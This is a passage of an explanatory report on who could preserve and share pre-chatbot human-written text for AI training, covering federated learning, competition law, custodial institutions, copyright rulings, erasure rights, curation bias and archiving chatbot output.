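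For sensitive data, Burden and colleagues suggest federated learning, which lets a developer train on text without receiving a copy. The developer sends its current model to each data holder. Each holder trains the model on its own text for a while and returns the adjusted weights. The developer then averages them, giving more influence to holders with more data:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k$$

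Here $w_k$ is the set of weights from holder $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples that holder trained on, and $n$ is the total across all $K$ holders. The developer repeats the process until the model stops improving.

The holders need computers for this, but the cost can be modest. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on one pass through the Harvard books would take about 10,000 hours on a single high-end processor, or $25,000 at $2.50 an hour. A model a hundred times larger would cost about $2.5 million. The finished model may still reproduce passages it has memorised, so keeping the text in place does not fully protect it. The developer also can't inspect the text for errors or leaked test questions. If an established AI company holds the data, a newcomer has to send its unfinished model to a competitor, a problem that an independent trustee would remove.

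Burden and colleagues admit that a breach or tampering is possible, and that the trustee would have to remain well funded and politically independent for decades. Old web crawls are already widely held, so the privacy risk comes mainly from material that was never public, but that material is also the best reason for having a trustee.

### Why existing law gives newcomers little help

European competition authorities can act against contracts that restrict competition, such as one that forbids a publisher from licensing its archive to more than one AI company. They can also approve a merger on condition that the merged company opens its datasets to others. Burden and colleagues consider both powers fairly easy to use, but neither helps when a company simply keeps its own data to itself.

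A newcomer would then have to rely on Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position. The newcomer would have to prove that the data holder dominates the relevant market, that refusing access keeps competitors out, and that the holder has no good justification. The holder can cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy as its justification. European courts have also often asked whether the withheld resource is indispensable, and a company that refuses to share its old web crawl can argue that Common Crawl is an alternative.

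These cases take years. Sun Microsystems complained in 1998 that Microsoft was withholding information that competing servers needed to work with Windows, and Microsoft did not lose its court challenge to the resulting decision until 2007. An AI company that won might still gain little. Burden and colleagues note that the court could order anything from a full copy of the data to federated training, probably for a fee.

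In 2021 Germany adopted a rule specifically for companies that depend on a competitor's data, but it has not yet proved effective. Burden and colleagues suspect that AI start-ups rarely use such rules because they need venture capital, and few investors would back a business plan that depends on winning a long lawsuit against a technology giant.

The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids some of this delay by placing standing duties on very large platforms. One provision requires dominant search engines to share data on searches and clicks with competitors. The act does not directly address AI, but Burden and colleagues think lawmakers could amend it relatively easily. The Data Act concerns data from connected products such as cars and appliances. The AI Act's rules on data quality bind developers of AI systems, but Burden and colleagues would also like duties for data holders.

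In September 2025 a US federal judge ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which shows that courts can compel companies to share data. But the order followed a long monopoly case about search and did not cover Google's scanned books.

New legislation on compulsory sharing would avoid these limits. Burden and colleagues favour acting early because contamination will become harder to reverse, though they expect no coordinated international response soon. Their precautionary argument is convincing for cheap measures, such as making more copies of old crawls, but less so for forcing companies to hand over private data, because that would harm people's privacy even if contamination turned out to be a minor problem.

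### Who could look after the text

AI companies can afford to store text and have a commercial reason to do it, but that reason can disappear. In 2009 Yahoo closed GeoCities, which hosted millions of amateur web pages. Volunteers and the Internet Archive copied much of what survives before the site closed. MySpace admitted in 2019 that it had lost about twelve years of uploaded music while moving its files. An AI company would also be a poor judge of its competitors' requests for access, and outsiders would distrust it, as they distrusted OpenAI's control over FrontierMath.

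National libraries have the strongest legal powers to collect material. Since 2013 the British Library and five other deposit libraries have been able to copy British websites without asking permission. The same rules generally let people read those copies only on library premises, and only one person in each library can read a given copy at a time. These limits protect publishers but make the collection almost useless for training. The Library of Congress received every public tweet from 2006 to 2017, a large record of informal human writing. Years later, it had still not opened the collection to researchers.

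At the government's request, Norway's national library used its collection to train language models without handing over the collection itself. It trained models with and without copyrighted material, and its researchers and their partners reported the results in 2024. Newspapers and non-fiction books improved performance in Norwegian, while fiction may have reduced it. Publishers and developers can also use such results as evidence when negotiating a price.

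Universities have experience with controlled access. HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries based at the University of Michigan, holds more than 18 million scanned volumes. In 2014 an American appeals court ruled that it could make copyrighted books searchable. HathiTrust's research centre built secure computers that let scholars analyse the text but take away only their results. But universities depend on grants and donors, some of whom have a stake in the outcome. Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the Harvard project that produced Institutional Books.

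The Internet Archive has the best record of collecting web pages. In Current Affairs' *Who Will Save the Internet From Disappearing?*, Mark Graham, who directs its Wayback Machine, said it collects more than a billion addresses a day. Its staff also supply over 500 affidavits a year to lawyers who want to use archived pages as evidence. Graham said that, as far as he knew, courts had always accepted these affidavits, which is a good reason to trust the archive's dates.

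Yet the Internet Archive has no power to demand copies. An American appeals court ruled in 2024 that its lending of scanned books infringed copyright, and the Archive has removed more than 500,000 titles from lending. News publishers are also restricting its crawlers. Nieman Lab counted more than 340 American local news sites that were limiting its access, Techdirt reported in June 2026. The New York Times uses technical blocks that go beyond the usual request for crawlers to stay away, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

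Publishers' fear that AI companies use the Wayback Machine as a back door has some foundation. In 2023 The Washington Post found that the Wayback Machine ranked 187th among the 15 million domains in C4. Graham called the fear "understandable, but unfounded", the Internet Archive reported. The blocks can also hurt the publishers. *We Are ‘Collateral Damage’ in the Fight Between AI Companies and Publishers* (Open Access Tracking Project, 2026) summarises a podcast in which Graham recalled a New York Times researcher thanking him for material that the newspaper couldn't find in its own archives.

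An international body could share access more fairly among countries, but it would have only the powers and money that governments gave it. Some of those governments might press it to remove documents they disliked. The Svalbard seed vault in Norway avoids many disputes because each depositor still owns its seeds and only that depositor can withdraw them. A text vault on the same terms would protect collections from loss but would not give newcomers access.

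None of these institutions combines the power to collect material, long-term funding and the freedom to share what it holds. Splitting the work therefore looks more practical than creating a single trustee. National libraries could collect the material, several institutions in different countries could hold copies, and universities could run the secure computers.

### Consent, payment and the courts

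Copyright usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so most of the web is still in copyright. According to a policy brief from King's College London, developers use such work without permission or payment, and little is known about the datasets they train on.

In the United States, the central question is whether training counts as fair use. This doctrine allows some copying without permission, depending on the copy's purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, as was scanning books the company had bought. He also ruled that downloading millions of books from pirate sites to build a permanent library was not fair use.

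Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported that a judge gave final approval in July 2026 and rejected objections that the settlement was too small. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that it covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files, but many were duplicates, and a book qualified only if its owner had registered the copyright in time. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, and the settlement pays for past copying without licensing future training.

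The case shows developers how to build a private corpus lawfully, but it doesn't help anyone share one. A trustee that sent copies to dozens of developers could not claim that each file merely replaced one printed book, which was part of Alsup's reason for allowing the scans. Under the HathiTrust ruling, the trustee's safest course in the United States might be to keep the text and let others run programs on it.

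Courts have reached different results in other cases:

| Case | Court and date | What the defendant copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | US district court, June 2025 | Bought and pirated books | Lawful, except for the pirated library |
| Kadrey v. Meta | US district court, June 2025 | Pirated books, for training | Lawful on the evidence presented |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich regional court, November 2025 | Song lyrics that a model had memorised | Unlawful |
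| Kneschke v. LAION | Hamburg appeal court, December 2025 | A photograph, while compiling a dataset | Lawful |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | US appeals court, September 2026 | Summaries of legal decisions, for a search tool | Unlawful |

The judge in the Meta case thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model could flood the market with competing works. The authors who sued lost because they presented too little evidence of such harm. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that this decision and the one in *Bartz* depended on the facts of each case.

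The ruling against Ross was the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross, a start-up, had used material derived from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing search tool. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that the decision threatens chatbot makers, though he writes for a group that lobbies for copyright owners. But the judges said that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. As of November 2026, American courts had not settled whether AI training can be fair use, according to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

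A 2019 European Union directive makes copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the analysis of large amounts of material by computer. Research organisations, libraries and archives may copy works they can lawfully access if the copying is for scientific research, and may keep the copies so that others can check their results. Anyone else may also mine works unless the owner opts out, but may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. A university could therefore keep a permanent research corpus, while a company relying on the general exception probably could not.

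Whether these exceptions extend to training a commercial model is disputed. Rosati (2025) calls licensing "inescapable" in the subtitle of *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, and concludes in a separate paper that no exception in EU or British law fully covers the training process. The Hamburg ruling is more encouraging for custodians, because LAION is a non-profit that compiled its dataset for others to use.

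Licensing everything at the price of the *Bartz* settlement would be unaffordable. If $3,000 buys a book as long as the average Harvard volume, a token costs about 1.2 cents, and 12 trillion tokens would cost roughly $146 billion. But that price settled a piracy lawsuit, and a normal licence for a web page would cost far less. A custodian could negotiate with publishers and authors' societies for the most valuable works and let other writers opt out. Some writers object on principle to AI training, and payment would not satisfy them.

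There is also a practical reason to pay people who write now. *Training Data Governance* (Fagan, 2026) describes how AI summaries reduce visits to the sites they draw on, and how those sites respond with paywalls, restrictions and lawsuits. If the sites close, there will be less new human text to collect.

### Erasing a person from a fixed archive

Old web pages contain names, addresses, medical stories and things people wrote as teenagers. European data protection law lets people ask an organisation to erase data about them. The law makes an exception for archiving in the public interest and for research, but only if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one person's forum posts from a corpus of trillions of tokens would rarely have either effect.

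Archives do not always win when they invoke freedom of expression. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered a newspaper's online archive, which named a driver who had caused a fatal accident in 1994. Belgian courts had ordered the newspaper to replace his name with a letter online, though it remained in the printed edition. The European court accepted the order by 12 votes to 5.

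As with copyright removals, a custodian can delete a document but keep its hash, so that the rest of the collection still matches the published root. But if the document was short and predictable, someone could guess its contents, hash each guess and look for a match. The custodian can prevent this by joining a long random number $r$ to each document $d$ before hashing:

$$h = H(r \,\|\, d)$$

If the custodian later deletes both $r$ and $d$, nobody can use $h$ to check a guess. The custodian has to include the random number when first building the corpus, because it must go into the original hash.

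A trustee that controls access can remove a document from every copy it manages, but Common Crawl can't delete files that thousands of people have already downloaded. Because open copying makes removal difficult but protects a collection from loss and censorship, it suits published books and public web pages better than private letters or support calls. Even a trustee can't easily remove one document's influence from a trained model, so it should handle sensitive removal requests before it grants access.

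### Who decides what belongs in a corpus

Anyone who collects text must leave out most of what exists. Graham told Current Affairs that the Wayback Machine saves only a tiny part of YouTube and that Meta makes Facebook and Instagram hard to archive. His team looks for material that may have cultural or historical value and might soon disappear. When the US State Department was about to delete old social media posts, the team identified about 700 embassy and diplomat accounts and checked that it had captured their posts.

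Later filtering can introduce its own bias. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that a word blocklist used to clean C4 had removed 42 per cent of the documents that a classifier associated with African American English, but only 6 per cent of those associated with white Americans' English. The following year, Gururangan and colleagues ran a copy of GPT-3's quality filter on American school newspapers and found that it gave higher scores to those from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas.

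A "representative" corpus can represent what people write or what they read. Millions of blogs that nobody visits would dominate the first kind, while a few popular newspapers and novels would dominate the second. The best policy is probably to keep a broad raw collection, record how each document got in, and publish filtered versions separately, so that users who disagree with a filter can start again from the raw text. Nobody can undo a decision not to collect something, so people from different regions and language communities should help decide what to collect.

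Some communities don't want outsiders to make that choice. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading phrases. About 2,500 volunteers produced some 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. Te Hiku has refused to give the recordings to large technology companies, and its licence requires any use to benefit Māori. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model, released in 2022, on about 1,400 hours of Māori audio, and Te Hiku objected that the company had taken the language without consent.

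The Lakota Language Consortium, an American non-profit, recorded Lakota elders and claimed copyright in teaching materials based on the recordings. In 2022 the Standing Rock Sioux tribal council voted to banish the consortium. Copyright normally belongs to whoever writes a text or makes a recording, so a community may have no legal claim to its own stories. The OECD's *From co-generated data to generative AI* (2024) identifies significant gaps in the rights that communities and collectives have over data.

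The CARE principles, which an international network of Indigenous researchers published in 2019, would fill part of this gap. They call for collective benefit, Indigenous authority to control the data, responsibility and ethics. A custodian could follow them by storing a community's material separately within the corpus and letting the community decide on each request for access. This would make the corpus less open, including for small languages, which already have the least text. But people who expect to lose control of their recordings may stop making them, which would leave even less material.

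Storing everything locally is risky. Graham points out that only about three Maya books and 30 wooden tablets from Easter Island survive, after deliberate efforts to destroy those cultures' records. A sealed copy in another country would protect a community's material without letting anyone train on it.

### Keeping what chatbots write

Graham-Cumming set up his website to help people find text free of machine writing. Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds* reports that Maurice Chiodo, one of Burden's co-authors, made the same distinction in an interview with The Register, calling earlier data "clean" and later data "dirty".

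Graham thinks archivists should save machine-written text as well. He told CNN in November 2025 that his team writes hundreds of questions based on the news each day, puts them to chatbots, and saves both the questions and the answers. The team also saves the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. More and more people get their news from chatbots and AI summaries, and historians of the 2020s will want to know what those people read.

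The two aims are compatible as long as archivists store the two kinds of text separately. Saved answers could even help people who want clean human text, because detector makers could test their tools on fresh machine-written examples with a known date and source. At 500 answers a day and 400 words each, the project would collect 73 million words a year, which is more than enough for such tests and would cost very little to store.

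An archivist who saves chatbot answers by asking her own questions would capture little of what people actually read, because answers can depend on the user's location, settings and earlier conversations. People could donate their conversations, but those contain private details and would raise the same problems of consent and erasure as old emails. Archivists need to label any answers they save as machine-written when they collect them, because a detector may not recognise them later.
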